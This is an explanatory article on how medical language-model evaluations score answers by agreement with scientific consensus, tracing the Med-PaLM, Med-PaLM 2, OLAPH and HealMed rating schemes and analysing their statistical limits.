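# Agreement with scientific consensus as a scoring criterion in medical LLM evaluations

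## What it means to score a medical answer against consensus

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to text. Many people, including physicians, ask them medical questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day used its chatbot ChatGPT for health questions in early 2026. In a survey of more than 1,000 physicians, 45% used OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature.

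Developers and academic researchers test the quality of language models' medical answers, and many of their tests give credit for agreeing with scientific consensus, the position that most experts in a field accept at a given time. This scoring rule, called a consensus criterion, separates good answers from bad ones well as long as the experts are right and the patient is typical. The difficult case is a correct answer that departs from the consensus.

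### From examination questions to open answers

Early tests of medical language models were mostly exams. MedQA, one of the best known, has 1,273 test questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each has four or five options, and a program marks the model's choice against an answer key. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) reported 67.6% on MedQA for a Google model, more than 17 percentage points above the previous best. By 2026 the top score in a comparison of fourteen models was 94.7%, against 87.0% for human experts.

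*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), the source of that comparison, also measured how much such scores depend on the question format. Twelve of the models answered the same 2,576 examination questions with the answer options and then without them. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost roughly 24 points or more. The strongest models could also reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the options alone. Those questions may have been in their training data, although a distinctive set of options can also make the question easier to guess.

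Some of the fall probably comes from the questions themselves. One item in MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-examination questions, is about which of four ultrasound findings is most strongly linked to an abnormal number of chromosomes. Without the four options, a model can name a finding that the examiners never listed, and a grader that compares the reply with the key will mark it wrong even if it is a good answer.

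Examinations also differ from practice because experts write each case to have a generally preferred answer, while many medical decisions have none, as Singhal and colleagues point out. Changing the format of the examination does not remove this difference. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) checked popular benchmarks against real clinical data and found significant gaps in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

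In an open-ended evaluation, a model answers a question in free text instead of choosing from a list of options, and a judge scores the answer using a scale or rubric that defines what the judge must decide. For example, a member of the public asked the US National Library of Medicine whether second-hand smoke could cause early macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. A model may answer such a question in a sentence or a page. The judge may be a physician, a layperson or an automated grader, which is a language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion. Simple text matching is inadequate because a correct answer can take many forms and a single answer can mix true and false statements.

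Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and found that judges mostly used Likert scales, which run, for example, from 1 for inaccurate to 5 for accurate. Most of the studies covered 100 model outputs or fewer. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, instead used rubrics, which split the judgement into separate criteria. They wrote 2,500 Chinese clinical cases and gave each one 30 criteria, which an answer either meets or misses. When physicians answered 285 of these cases, their answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. A low rubric score can therefore mean that an answer left out much of what the rubric covers, even if nothing in the answer was wrong.

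The judge still needs a standard to compare the answer with. The smoking question comes with a reference answer, which gives a two- to fivefold increase in risk for smokers and leaves the reader to infer the risk from second-hand smoke. Singhal and colleagues instead asked clinicians how each answer related to the scientific and clinical consensus, because many of the reference answers came from automated tools or from non-clinicians such as librarians.

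### Three meanings of "consensus"

Scoring a medical answer against consensus means comparing it with what the field accepts. For example, eye specialists accept that smoking raises the risk of macular degeneration. The field's position doesn't depend on the evaluation, so a judge has to find out what it is and may get it wrong.

Other evaluators use "consensus" to mean a vote on one answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had physicians label model answers as correct or incorrect, or abstain. They defined physician consensus on an answer as a simple majority of the labels, excluding abstentions. For 3,600 of the 3,800 questions, the panel started with two physicians, so two matching labels made a consensus. A plainer name for this is rater agreement. It was moderate to substantial across the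 ten physicians, with a mean Cohen's kappa between pairs of 0.612, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

"Consensus" can also describe a scoring criterion that a panel has approved. Zheng and colleagues drew part of each rubric from a bank of 73 "consensus criteria" on matters such as safety, communication and compliance with local regulations. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has 34 consensus criteria, and several physicians approved each one's relevance to a conversation. A panel might agree, for example, that an answer about chest pain should tell the person when to seek emergency care. That is a decision about what to score, and it need not correspond to any finding on which a scientific field has a position.

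These three things do not always occur together. Physicians who graded HealthBench answers disagreed about whether an answer met an approved criterion in 22.5% of cases, according to Borgohain and Mariathas, and in 25.8% of cases where the criterion was about emergency referral. They disagreed even though the panel had already agreed that the criterion mattered. Two raters with the same outdated training can also agree on a label that most of their field would reject.

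### Guidelines, standard of care and certainty of evidence

A field's consensus is usually written down as a clinical practice guideline, a set of recommendations for care published by a professional society or health authority. Writing one means gathering the evidence systematically, grading it and agreeing on recommendations, which often takes years. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) notes that guidelines can go out of date between revisions. Reference works for clinicians, such as *BMJ Best Practice* and UpToDate, add new evidence more continuously.

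Standard of care is a legal and professional term for the care that a reasonably competent clinician would give in the same circumstances. A guideline can serve as evidence of that standard but does not define it. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) write in *Position* that, under American law, following a guideline may protect a physician against a malpractice claim, but departing from one is not in itself malpractice. They therefore warn that guideline-based reasoning in medical AI can be defensible without being accurate.

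Recommendations also differ in how much evidence supports them. Many guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and separately rates the recommendation as strong or weak. Experts can therefore agree on a recommendation while also agreeing that the evidence for it is of low certainty. A judge who can only mark an answer as for or against the consensus cannot record that difference. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the physicians who wrote the criteria tried to preserve it by distinguishing "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of".

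### Why evaluators use consensus as a stand-in for correctness

Evaluations score medical answers against consensus partly to save labour. A page of medical advice may contain a dozen claims, and checking each one against the trials would take a literature search. Singhal and colleagues had nine clinicians for three sets of 140 answers, and one clinician rated each answer. Personal experience is a poor substitute for the search because, as Kaul and Khurshid observe, clinicians see what happened to a patient under the treatment they chose but never what would have happened under another. Guideline writers have already checked the evidence, so a rater who knows the guideline can apply their conclusions in a minute.

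There is also a statistical argument, which Kaul and Khurshid grant even though they criticise the practice: a majority usually errs less than the average individual clinician. The arithmetic is easiest to see with numerical estimates. If several clinicians estimate a quantity whose true value is *t*, and *m* is the mean of their estimates *x*, then

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x* − *t*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)²

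The squared error of a group's mean estimate equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three clinicians think that a drug lowers a risk by 10%, 20% and 30%, and the truth is 15%. Their squared errors average about 92, while the squared error of their mean, 20%, is 25. On this measure, the group's mean never does worse than its average member, but it does better only when the members disagree. If all three had learned the same wrong figure from the same textbook, pooling their estimates would not reduce the error.

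If consensus is usually right, most departures from it will be errors. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, the consensus is right on 950, and a model departs from it on 10% of the questions, equally often whether the consensus is right or wrong. The model is wrong in the 95 departures where the consensus is right, and may be right in the 5 where the consensus is wrong. A rater who marks down all 100 departures therefore makes at most 5 mistakes.

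That result depends on two assumptions. The first is how often consensus is wrong. Studies of medical reversal, in which better evidence overturns an accepted practice, give some information about this rate. The second is that the model is no more likely to depart from consensus when consensus is wrong, which becomes a less safe assumption as models improve. If a model departed on only 5 of the 950 questions where consensus is right and on 25 of the 50 where it is wrong, it could be right in 25 of its 30 departures, and the same rater would be penalising mostly good answers.

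The last reason is that somebody may act on what the model writes. Singhal and colleagues told their raters to assume this when they estimated how likely an answer was to cause harm and how severe the harm might be. A person who reads advice at home may have no physician to catch a mistake. Accepted advice carries risks that clinicians already know and watch for, whereas an untested idea may carry risks that nobody has described. This argument for caution would hold even if unorthodox answers were right fairly often.

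An answer can agree with consensus and still be wrong. Tam and colleagues list accuracy, currency and agreement with established facts as separate qualities of an answer, and a single question about consensus merges them. Singhal and colleagues themselves caution that medical consensus changes over time, often reflects discrimination, and may not exist for groups that are small or have little power. Kaul and Khurshid also object that if a test uses expert opinion as the truth, it cannot show that a model does better than the experts.

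### Four ways to be correct and unorthodox

An *early* answer relies on evidence not yet reflected in guidelines. In the mid-1980s, most doctors treated stomach ulcers with acid-reducing drugs. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had already reported a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, in the stomachs of ulcer patients, but an American expert panel did not endorse antibiotics for such infections until 1994. A judge would have marked advice to treat the infection as contrary to consensus in 1986 but given it full credit in 1996.

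A *patient-specific* answer suits the patient in the question but would not suit a typical patient. Kaul and Khurshid retell the case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs. Physicians usually treat such swelling by increasing the dose of a diuretic, a drug that removes fluid. Her physician recognised that another medicine was causing the swelling, so he or she stopped it and lowered the diuretic dose. The general recommendation is still sound, but applying it to this patient would be a mistake. Bergamaschi and colleagues, who build an evaluation on accepted recommendations, acknowledge that clinicians often have sound reasons to depart from them, such as a patient's multiple illnesses, a patient's preferences and local constraints.

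A *regional* answer follows standard practice in a country other than the one whose rules the judge applies. A blood pressure of 135/85 in the clinic counts as stage 1 hypertension under the American Heart Association's stages, while Japanese guidelines put the threshold for diagnosis at 140/90. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, which required replacing the American stages with the Japanese ones, among many other changes. They compared their version with a plain machine translation across 18 models. On the criteria whose text they had changed, 17.7% of the verdicts flipped, against 7.3% when the grader repeated the same grading. Some of those changes were only to wording, so the figures do not isolate the effect of foreign medical rules. They show that unsuitable criteria can misjudge individual answers while leaving the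 ranking of the models broadly the same.

A *contested* answer takes one side where the field has no settled position. For example, large European and American trials of blood tests for prostate cancer reached different results, and professional bodies give different advice on whether a healthy man of 60 should have one. An answer that recommends the test neither agrees with a consensus nor opposes one, because none exists. The clinicians who rated Med-PaLM, the Google model in the 2023 paper, could record that there was no clear consensus, which a simple yes-or-no criterion does not allow. Nobody may know at the time of scoring whether a contested answer is correct, but a judge can assess whether it tells the reader that experts disagree.

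## Med-PaLM: the question put to clinicians in 2022

In December 2022, researchers at Google released a preprint that described Med-PaLM, a language model adapted to medical questions, and a method for grading its answers. Singhal and colleagues published the final version in *Nature* the following July. The models in the study are now obsolete, but later evaluators kept using its question about consensus and also adapted it to compare two answers.

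The team started from Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google had trained to follow written instructions. Flan-PaLM did well on examinations, but its answers to ordinary health questions were often poor. To make Med-PaLM, the team used instruction prompt tuning, which takes little compute. They left the model unchanged and put 100 vectors, which work like artificial words, in front of every prompt. They then trained the 1.84 million numbers in those vectors to bring the output closer to a small set of example answers.

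Five clinicians in the US and the UK wrote the examples by answering a random sample of consumer questions. They discarded questions they felt unable to answer ideally, for instance because nobody knew the information needed, which left 65 examples. Med-PaLM therefore had little or no guidance on how to answer questions that medicine has not settled, although such questions could still appear in the test.

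### The wording of the question

Singhal and colleagues took an earlier scheme for judging health text and held focus groups and interviews with clinicians in the UK, the US and India to find out what else to ask. Agreement with consensus was one of the items they added. The preprint lists twelve questions for clinicians, and the first reads: "How does the answer relate to the consensus in the scientific and clinical community?" Raters had three options:

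- The answer is aligned with a prevailing consensus.
- The answer is opposed to a consensus.
- No clear consensus exists on the question.

The team gave well-accepted clinical practice guidelines as an example of a consensus. They did not name a specific guideline, so a rater in India and a rater in the US could each apply the one they knew. They also offered no option for a mixed answer. If nine statements in an answer matched the consensus and one contradicted it, the rater had to decide whether the matches or the contradiction mattered more.

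The options also combine a judgement about the answer ("aligned" or "opposed") with a judgement about the question ("no clear consensus"). In the preprint, Singhal and colleagues describe the "no clear consensus" category as also covering questions that were impossible to answer.

To refine the form, the team asked three qualified clinicians to rate the same 25 question-and-answer pairs from each of three datasets. The team then interviewed the clinicians, revised the wording and response options, and wrote instructions with example ratings. They repeated this until the clinicians approached the task the same way, and took this as a sign the instructions were usable. This procedure improves agreement among raters but does not test whether they are right about what the field accepts.

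### Who answered and who judged

The test had 140 consumer questions. The team drew 100 at random from HealthSearchQA, its own collection of common search-engine questions, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" Another 20 came from LiveQA, the source of the question about second-hand smoke, and 20 from MedicationQA, a set of questions about medicines, such as how Valium affects the brain. None of the 140 were among the 65 training examples.

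Each question received an answer from Flan-PaLM, one from Med-PaLM and one from a clinician. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up paper on Med-PaLM 2, adds that the clinicians had no time limit, could consult reference materials and wrote for a layperson of average reading ability.

A separate panel of nine clinicians from the US, the UK and India then rated the 420 answers. Each answer received one rating, so each clinician rated about 47. The team did not tell them where an answer came from, but they may sometimes have guessed from its length. The median length was 565.5 characters for Med-PaLM's answers and 337.5 for the clinician-written answers.

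### What the headline figure counts

The panel judged 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers to be aligned with consensus, compared with 92.6% of Med-PaLM's and 92.9% of the clinicians'. That is about 87 of 140 answers for Flan-PaLM and 130 each for Med-PaLM and the clinicians. By this measure, a small amount of tuning brought a language model level with clinicians.

The remaining answers either opposed a consensus or concerned a question without one, and the headline figure counts both as not aligned. Singhal and colleagues give the three-way split in their supplement, but the labels are misprinted. The row headed "no consensus" holds the figures that the article reports as aligned. The table below makes the simplest correction, swapping the labels "aligned" and "no consensus". It also includes the main ratings on other questions.

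| Clinicians' rating, % of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| Opposed to consensus | 19.0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| No clear consensus | 19.1 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Important content missing | 47.6 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| Possible harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Incorrect recall of knowledge | 23.1 | 16.9 | 3.6 |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
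| Such content, of great clinical significance | 8.3 | 10.7 | 0 |

All three columns cover the same 140 questions, and whether a field has a consensus on a question does not depend on who answers it. If raters had used the "no clear consensus" option as written, the three figures in that row should have been about equal. But raters chose it for about 27 of Flan-PaLM's answers and 7 of the clinicians'. So on at least 20 or so questions, raters recorded no consensus when judging one answer and a consensus when judging another. Correcting the labels differently would not remove this discrepancy.

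Two possible reasons are that raters disagreed about what the field accepts, or that some used the option for answers too vague to classify. In either case, the row is not a reliable count of unsettled questions.

Experts disagree about whether a healthy man of 60 should have a blood test for prostate cancer, and a good answer explains this. A rater who follows the instructions will choose "no clear consensus" for that answer, which lowers the headline figure as much as a dangerous answer that contradicts a guideline. If a share *u* of the questions is unsettled, a perfect set of answers can score at most 1 − *u*, which is 95% when 7 of 140 questions are unsettled.

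The scoring rule allows a model that gives worse answers to score higher. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, 10 of them unsettled, two models both give accepted answers to the other 90. The first model explains the disagreement on all 10 unsettled questions, gets no credit for them, and scores 90%. The second confidently takes a side each time. On 4 of the 10, it happens to agree with the rater's national guideline, which the rater mistakes for the consensus, so the rater marks those answers as aligned and the model scores 94%.

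One remedy is to leave out the "no clear consensus" ratings and report aligned answers as a share of those that were either aligned or opposed. On the corrected labels, Flan-PaLM would score 76.5%, Med-PaLM 100% and the clinicians 97.7%. Med-PaLM's lead over Flan-PaLM would shrink from 31 points to about 24. But this removes unsettled questions from the score, so a model could answer them badly without lowering its result.

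### Aligned with consensus, and still containing errors

Another item on the form asked whether the answer contained any content that it shouldn't. Raters found inappropriate or incorrect content in 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's answers, 18.7% of Med-PaLM's and 1.4% of the clinicians'. The tuning that raised alignment with consensus by 31 points did not measurably reduce this kind of content, and Med-PaLM did far worse than clinicians on this item despite matching them on consensus.

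The small rise from 16.1% to 18.7%, about four answers, may be due to chance. In the follow-up, Singhal and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for Med-PaLM of roughly 12% to 25%, which includes Flan-PaLM's 16.1%. The rate on a closely related item, whether the answer mentioned an irrelevant or incorrect fact, fell from 23.1% to 16.9%. The large gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians is much harder to attribute to chance.

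Answers rated as aligned with consensus were not always correct. Since 92.6% and 18.7% add up to 111.3%, at least 11.3% of Med-PaLM's answers, or about 16, were rated both as aligned with consensus and as containing something inappropriate or incorrect. By the same calculation, at least 3.3%, or four or five answers, were rated as aligned but had inappropriate or incorrect content of great clinical significance.

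The two ratings are compatible because the consensus item applies to the answer as a whole, so a rater can base the verdict on its main message. On the content item, one sentence that should not be there is enough to flag the answer. That item also covers irrelevant or out-of-place material, so not every answer in the 18.7% contained a false statement.

A rater could reasonably mark an answer as aligned with consensus and still object to part of it, as one of the printed examples shows. Asked how to stop diarrhoea, Med-PaLM gave the standard advice to drink plenty of fluids and see a doctor if the problem lasted more than a few days. It also recommended salted crisps to replace lost electrolytes, although crisps are high in fat and its next sentence advised against high-fat foods.

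Singhal and colleagues offer a further explanation, which is length. Tuning may have taught Med-PaLM to write more detailed answers than Flan-PaLM. More detail means fewer omissions, and the share of answers with important content missing did fall from 47.6% to 15.3%. But each additional statement is another chance to be wrong. If every statement has the same independent probability *p* of being wrong, the probability that an answer with *n* statements contains at least one error is

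1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 2%, an answer with five statements has a 9.6% chance of containing an error, and one with ten statements has an 18.3% chance. A model that starts giving longer answers could therefore produce more answers with errors, even if its error rate per statement stayed the same or fell.

Answer length could explain the difference between the two models, but not much of the difference between Med-PaLM and the clinicians. Med-PaLM's median answer was about 1.7 times as long as the clinicians'. If clinicians had written answers of that length and made errors at their usual rate per word, about 2.3% of their answers would have contained inappropriate or incorrect content, far below Med-PaLM's 18.7%. This estimate assumes that the medians are typical and the errors are independent, but neither assumption is likely to account for an eightfold difference.

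Singhal and colleagues report that Med-PaLM scored 67.1% on MedQA, the licensing-style examination, compared with 67.6% for Flan-PaLM. They conclude that tuning changed how the model answered without significantly affecting its medical knowledge. If so, most of the 31-point rise in alignment came from presenting the same knowledge more fully and more as a clinician would. Over the same step, the shares of answers rated as having omissions and as possibly harmful fell by 32 and 24 points. This suggests that the consensus rating depends more on completeness and apparent safety than on whether each statement is true, though the evidence is weak because there were only three sources of answers.

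The clinicians' answers may include the opposite case, an answer that departs from consensus without being wrong. Raters marked about three of these answers as opposed to consensus but found inappropriate or incorrect content in only about two. So at least one answer was rated as opposed to consensus but free of such content. (If the misprinted labels need a different correction, there were more.) That answer may have been correct but unorthodox, it may have gone against consensus by leaving something out, or the rater may have made a mistake. The published totals don't show which, but the consensus score counted the answer as a failure regardless.

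### The authors' own caveats

Singhal and colleagues call their form a pilot and describe its questions as subjective and incomplete. They also warn that consensus changes over time, reflects discrimination and may be missing for some groups, all of which affect how the ratings should be read.

For years, laboratories estimated kidney function with equations that included a term for the patient's race, and in 2021 researchers published new equations without it. A patient who asked in 2015 whether that term was justified might have been told no. A rater at the time could have marked this answer as opposed to consensus, while a rater today would probably mark the same answer as aligned.

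The preprint covers missing consensus more fully than the final article. In it, Singhal and colleagues explain that a field may lack consensus on a particular group's health because the topic is controversial, the condition is rare in that group, or research on it has received less funding. Questions from such groups would fall into the "no clear consensus" category more often. Since the headline figure counts that category as a failure, a model that served these groups well could score lower than a model tested only on the concerns of the majority.

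"Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge" also points out that a language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so its answers may reflect an outdated consensus. It reports that this was not common in Med-PaLM. A clinician who has followed the latest guidelines will mark an outdated answer as opposed to the consensus, but one whose knowledge is about as old as the training text will mark it as aligned. For future models, the paper recommends answers based on authoritative sources that keep up with changes in consensus, and better ways of telling the user when the model is uncertain.

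### What single ratings and neutral questions leave untested

Each answer received only one rating, so agreement between clinicians can't be calculated. An answer marked as opposed to the consensus may have contradicted it, or may have gone to an unusually strict rater. Using nine clinicians from three countries reduces each one's influence on the totals, but it doesn't make individual ratings more reliable, and it adds differences between national guidelines to the differences between raters.

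The follow-up study partly filled this gap. Singhal and colleagues had three physicians rate each of Med-PaLM 2's answers to the same 140 questions and found a kappa above 0.8 for ten of the twelve items, including the one on consensus. They used Randolph's kappa, which defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if raters chose evenly among the options. That baseline is very low when nearly all answers belong in one category. Two raters who each marked a random 92% of answers as aligned and split the rest evenly between the other two options would still agree on about 85% of the answers, giving a kappa of about 0.77. A value above 0.8 is therefore only weak evidence that physicians agree on the difficult answers, which include nearly all the unorthodox ones.

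The questions were mostly short, general and neutral. Someone who asks how serious atrial fibrillation is, for example, does not mention age, other illnesses or medicines. Without a particular patient for whom the usual advice would be wrong, the study could not show how raters treat an answer that departs from a guideline for a good clinical reason. General questions also tend to have textbook answers, which helps explain why both Med-PaLM and the clinicians scored above 90%.

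For the follow-up, the team wrote 240 adversarial questions, meant to draw out harmful or biased answers, on subjects such as health inequality, drug use, COVID-19, suicide and medical misinformation. Four physicians rated each answer. Med-PaLM's answers were aligned with consensus in only 58.5% of ratings, compared with about 93% on the neutral questions. This was slightly below Flan-PaLM's score on the neutral questions.

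Part of this drop reflects worse answers. Ratings of no possible harm also fell, from 94.3% to 61.9%, and ratings of no inaccurate or irrelevant information fell from 81.4% to 65.1%. But the field is also less likely to have a settled position on inequality and misinformation, and the follow-up reports only the aligned share. The other 41.5% may include both answers that contradicted well-founded guidelines and answers to questions that no guideline covers.

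## Med-PaLM 2 and HealMed: comparing and grading answers on consensus

In March 2023, Google announced Med-PaLM 2, which used a newer base model. When physicians rated its answers to the same 140 questions one at a time, 91.7% of the ratings were "aligned with consensus", compared with 92.9% for Med-PaLM and 92.1% for physicians' own answers. Singhal and colleagues found neither difference statistically significant. With more than 90% of the ratings for every source aligned, the item could hardly distinguish them. It did distinguish the two models on the adversarial questions, where 76.9% of the ratings for Med-PaLM 2 were aligned, about 18 points more than for Med-PaLM.

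To find differences between the sources on ordinary questions, Singhal and colleagues had raters compare two answers directly. They expected this to reduce the differences between raters as well. A strict physician may pass fewer answers than a lenient one, but both can still prefer the same answer.

### A choice between two answers

The new item reads: "Which answer better reflects the current consensus of the scientific and clinical community?" The other eight items covered matters such as reasoning, omissions and possible harm. For each item, the rater chose one of the two answers or declared a tie.

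The team drew 1,000 consumer questions at random, mostly from HealthSearchQA, added the original 140 and removed duplicates, which left 1,066. The raters came from a pool of 15 physicians (six in the US, four in the UK and five in India) whose fields ranged from general practice to surgery. They did not know who had written each answer, and the two answers to each question appeared in random order. Three of the 15 had written some of the physicians' answers for the earlier study, but none rated their own. A display fault hid eight pairs of answers, so the results cover 1,058.

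The journal version, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), reports that Med-PaLM 2's answer better reflected the consensus in 72.9% of pairs (about 771), the physician's answer did in 11.8% (about 125), and the two tied in 15.3% (about 162). Med-PaLM 2's share rises to 86% if ties are excluded, or to 81% if each tie counts as half a win.

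None of these figures is the share of answers that agree with the consensus. A model could win 72.9% of comparisons whether nearly all the answers on both sides agree with the consensus or hardly any do.

### What a preference shows about correctness

The single ratings give some idea of which situation applied. On the 140 questions, 8.3% of the ratings of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 7.9% of the ratings of physicians' answers were not "aligned". If those rates held for the larger set, at most 16.2% of the pairs contained an answer that was not aligned. Raters picked a winner in 84.7% of pairs, so in at least 68.5% of pairs they preferred one of two answers that would both have been rated "aligned" on their own.

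Two published examples from a comparison of Med-PaLM 2 with Med-PaLM show what a rater's preference on consensus can mean. Asked about the best cure for typhoid, Med-PaLM wrote that there was no cure but that antibiotics could treat it. Med-PaLM 2 called antibiotics the best treatment and explained how the choice of drug depends on the patient. Antibiotics do cure typhoid, so the rater who preferred Med-PaLM 2 on consensus picked the more accurate answer.

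The other question was whether incontinence can be cured. Med-PaLM listed medication, surgery and behavioural changes, and added that a cure depends on the cause. Med-PaLM 2 said much the same at greater length, with examples and advice to see a doctor. Med-PaLM's answer does not contradict accepted medicine, but the rater again chose Med-PaLM 2 on consensus. The two verdicts look identical in the data, although only the first reflected an error.

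Length probably explains part of the 72.9% preference for Med-PaLM 2 on consensus. Its median answer to the 140 questions had 794 characters, more than twice as many as the physicians', and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length may have improved its ratings. The other items fit this explanation. Raters judged that the physician had left out more important information in 64.0% of pairs, and Med-PaLM 2 in only 6.3%. But they judged that Med-PaLM 2 had more inaccurate or irrelevant content in 26.6% of pairs, and the physician in 14.1%. The consensus result therefore resembles the completeness result much more than the accuracy result.

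The choice also depends on who makes it. The journal version adds a pilot with 20 questions that specialists had sent to a consultation service at Stanford. Specialists found the model's answer more useful than a generalist's 65% of the time, while generalists chose the two about equally often. The pilot was small and did not include the consensus item, but the rater's specialty could matter there too, because a physician outside a specialty may be less familiar with what it currently accepts. For the 1,066 questions, Singhal and colleagues did not measure how often two raters would have made the same choice, and they gave raters no examples of better and worse answers.

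Comparing answers can help identify the more accurate one if the evaluator defines "better" narrowly. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons while training a medical model, but only when all eight of the model's answers to a question have the same score. An automated grader then compares the answers in pairs, mainly on medical correctness. It compares each pair in both orders, and a preference that changes with the order does not count. Uncertain claims outside the listed criteria do not break a tie, so a correct but unfamiliar claim may earn an answer no credit, but it should not make the answer lose.

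Even a careful comparison gives only a relative result. If both answers repeat the same mistaken consensus, the better-written one wins. A tie can mean that both are right, that both are wrong, or that the field has no consensus.

### OLAPH: 99% agreement among three experts

In *OLAPH*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024) reused the nine items to check whether OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote good enough reference answers. They were building a set of medical questions with reference answers, but many of the questions had none, so they had GPT-4 write them. For about 200 patient questions that already had answers curated by physicians, three physicians from Seoul National University Hospital compared GPT-4's answers with the curated ones.

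The three experts reached 99% agreement on the consensus item. Jeong and colleagues counted agreement whenever at least two of them chose the same answer. If the experts could choose only between the two answers, at least two would always agree, so a result below 100% suggests that a third outcome, such as a tie, was possible.

Even with ties, the standard is easy to meet. Suppose that three raters ignore the answers and choose at random, in the proportions found for Med-PaLM 2: 72.9% for one side, 11.8% for the other and 15.3% ties. All three choose differently with probability

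6 × 0.729 × 0.118 × 0.153 ≈ 0.079

so at least two of them match 92% of the time. The experts did better than that, but 99% is far less impressive than it would be if all three had to agree. Agreement was also 98% or 99% on each of the other eight items, including the one on demographic bias, where most pairs of answers probably give raters little to disagree about.

Near-unanimity could mean that the experts recognised a real consensus or that few of the questions were contested. If experts agreed on all 190 routine questions in a set of 200, and on 8 of the 10 that divide the field, overall agreement would be 99%. The 10 contested questions, which matter most for unorthodox answers, would barely affect that figure. To test validity, an evaluator would need to report the contested questions separately. Because experts can share an outdated view, the evaluator would also need to compare their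 choices with something other than their own opinions, such as later trials.

Jeong and colleagues took the comparison, which measured preference between two answers, as evidence that GPT-4's answers were reliable enough to use as a key for other questions. They had GPT-4 write reference answers to thousands of these, including 3,077 from HealthSearchQA, and break each answer into short statements. A model's "hallucination" score is the share of these statements that its answer contradicts. The HealthSearchQA questions have about five statements each, so an answer that contradicts one of them gets a hallucination score of about 20%, even if the answer is right and GPT-4 was wrong.

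### HealMed's five-point scale

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) returned to rating one answer at a time, but used a scale instead of three categories. Ten models answered 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. Two medical experts fluent in English and the target language checked every translation. An automated grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on completeness, agreement with a reference answer, clinical consensus, clinical appropriateness and safety. The overall score is the mean of the five.

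The levels for clinical consensus are, in slightly shortened form:

- **5:** fully aligned with scientific and clinical consensus.
- **4:** mostly aligned, with minor ambiguity or imprecision.
- **3:** not clearly wrong, but the consensus status, supporting evidence or uncertainty is not clear enough.
- **2:** partly opposed to consensus, or containing claims that may conflict with it.
- **1:** clearly opposed to consensus, or strongly misrepresenting the evidence.

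Separating consensus from the reference answer is an improvement, because a reference answer is only one way of writing down what the field accepts. Chen and colleagues also told the grader not to penalise correct, relevant information merely because the reference lacks it. An answer that adds a newly proven treatment to the standard ones should therefore not lose marks, provided that the grader correctly identifies the treatment as effective. But an answer that directly contradicts the reference scores 1 on the scale for agreement with the reference, even if the answer is right and the reference is wrong.

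The separation between consensus and the other criteria is also incomplete. The grader is told to judge consensus independently of the reference, but it receives the reference in the same prompt and gives all five scores in one reply. Two published cases show how the effect on scores can vary. In an answer about adding quinoa and spirulina to fish feed, the grader flagged claims that were more certain than the reference. It gave 3 for agreement with the reference but 4 for consensus, matching the human expert's consensus score. In an answer on DNA sequencing methods, it flagged missing detail, which belongs under completeness, yet it gave 4 for consensus, while the expert gave 5.

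A single departure from consensus can also lower several scores. If the grader lowers only the consensus score from 5 to 1, an otherwise perfect answer still averages 4.2. But a grader that considers the advice wrong will probably also find it inappropriate, unsafe and in conflict with the reference. If it gives 2 on each of those scales, 1 for consensus and 5 for completeness, the average falls to 2.4.

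Translation creates another problem for answers that follow local practice. Half of the open-ended questions come from the American collection LiveQA. The experts checked that each translation preserved the meaning of the English, so American advice in a reference answer remains in the Japanese version. The grader can flag advice that does not suit a patient's location, but the flag does not affect the overall score.

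### How the grader's consensus scores compared with experts'

Chen and colleagues had medical experts score some of the same answers in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The 45 answers in each language came from three models answering 15 questions. The table gives the mean scores for consensus and for agreement with the reference.

| Language | Consensus, experts | Consensus, grader | Reference, experts | Reference, grader |
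|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.33 | 4.04 | 4.24 | 3.62 |
| Japanese | 4.82 | 4.20 | 4.76 | 3.71 |
| Thai | 4.12 | 4.11 | 3.64 | 3.62 |

The grader scored consensus 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than agreement with the reference in all three languages, so it distinguished between the two. The Thai experts made a similar distinction, while the Chinese and Japanese experts gave nearly the same mean score for both. The grader's consensus scores were close to the experts' in Thai, somewhat lower in Chinese and much lower in Japanese. Different experts scored each language, so the Japanese gap may be partly due to generous scoring by the Japanese experts.

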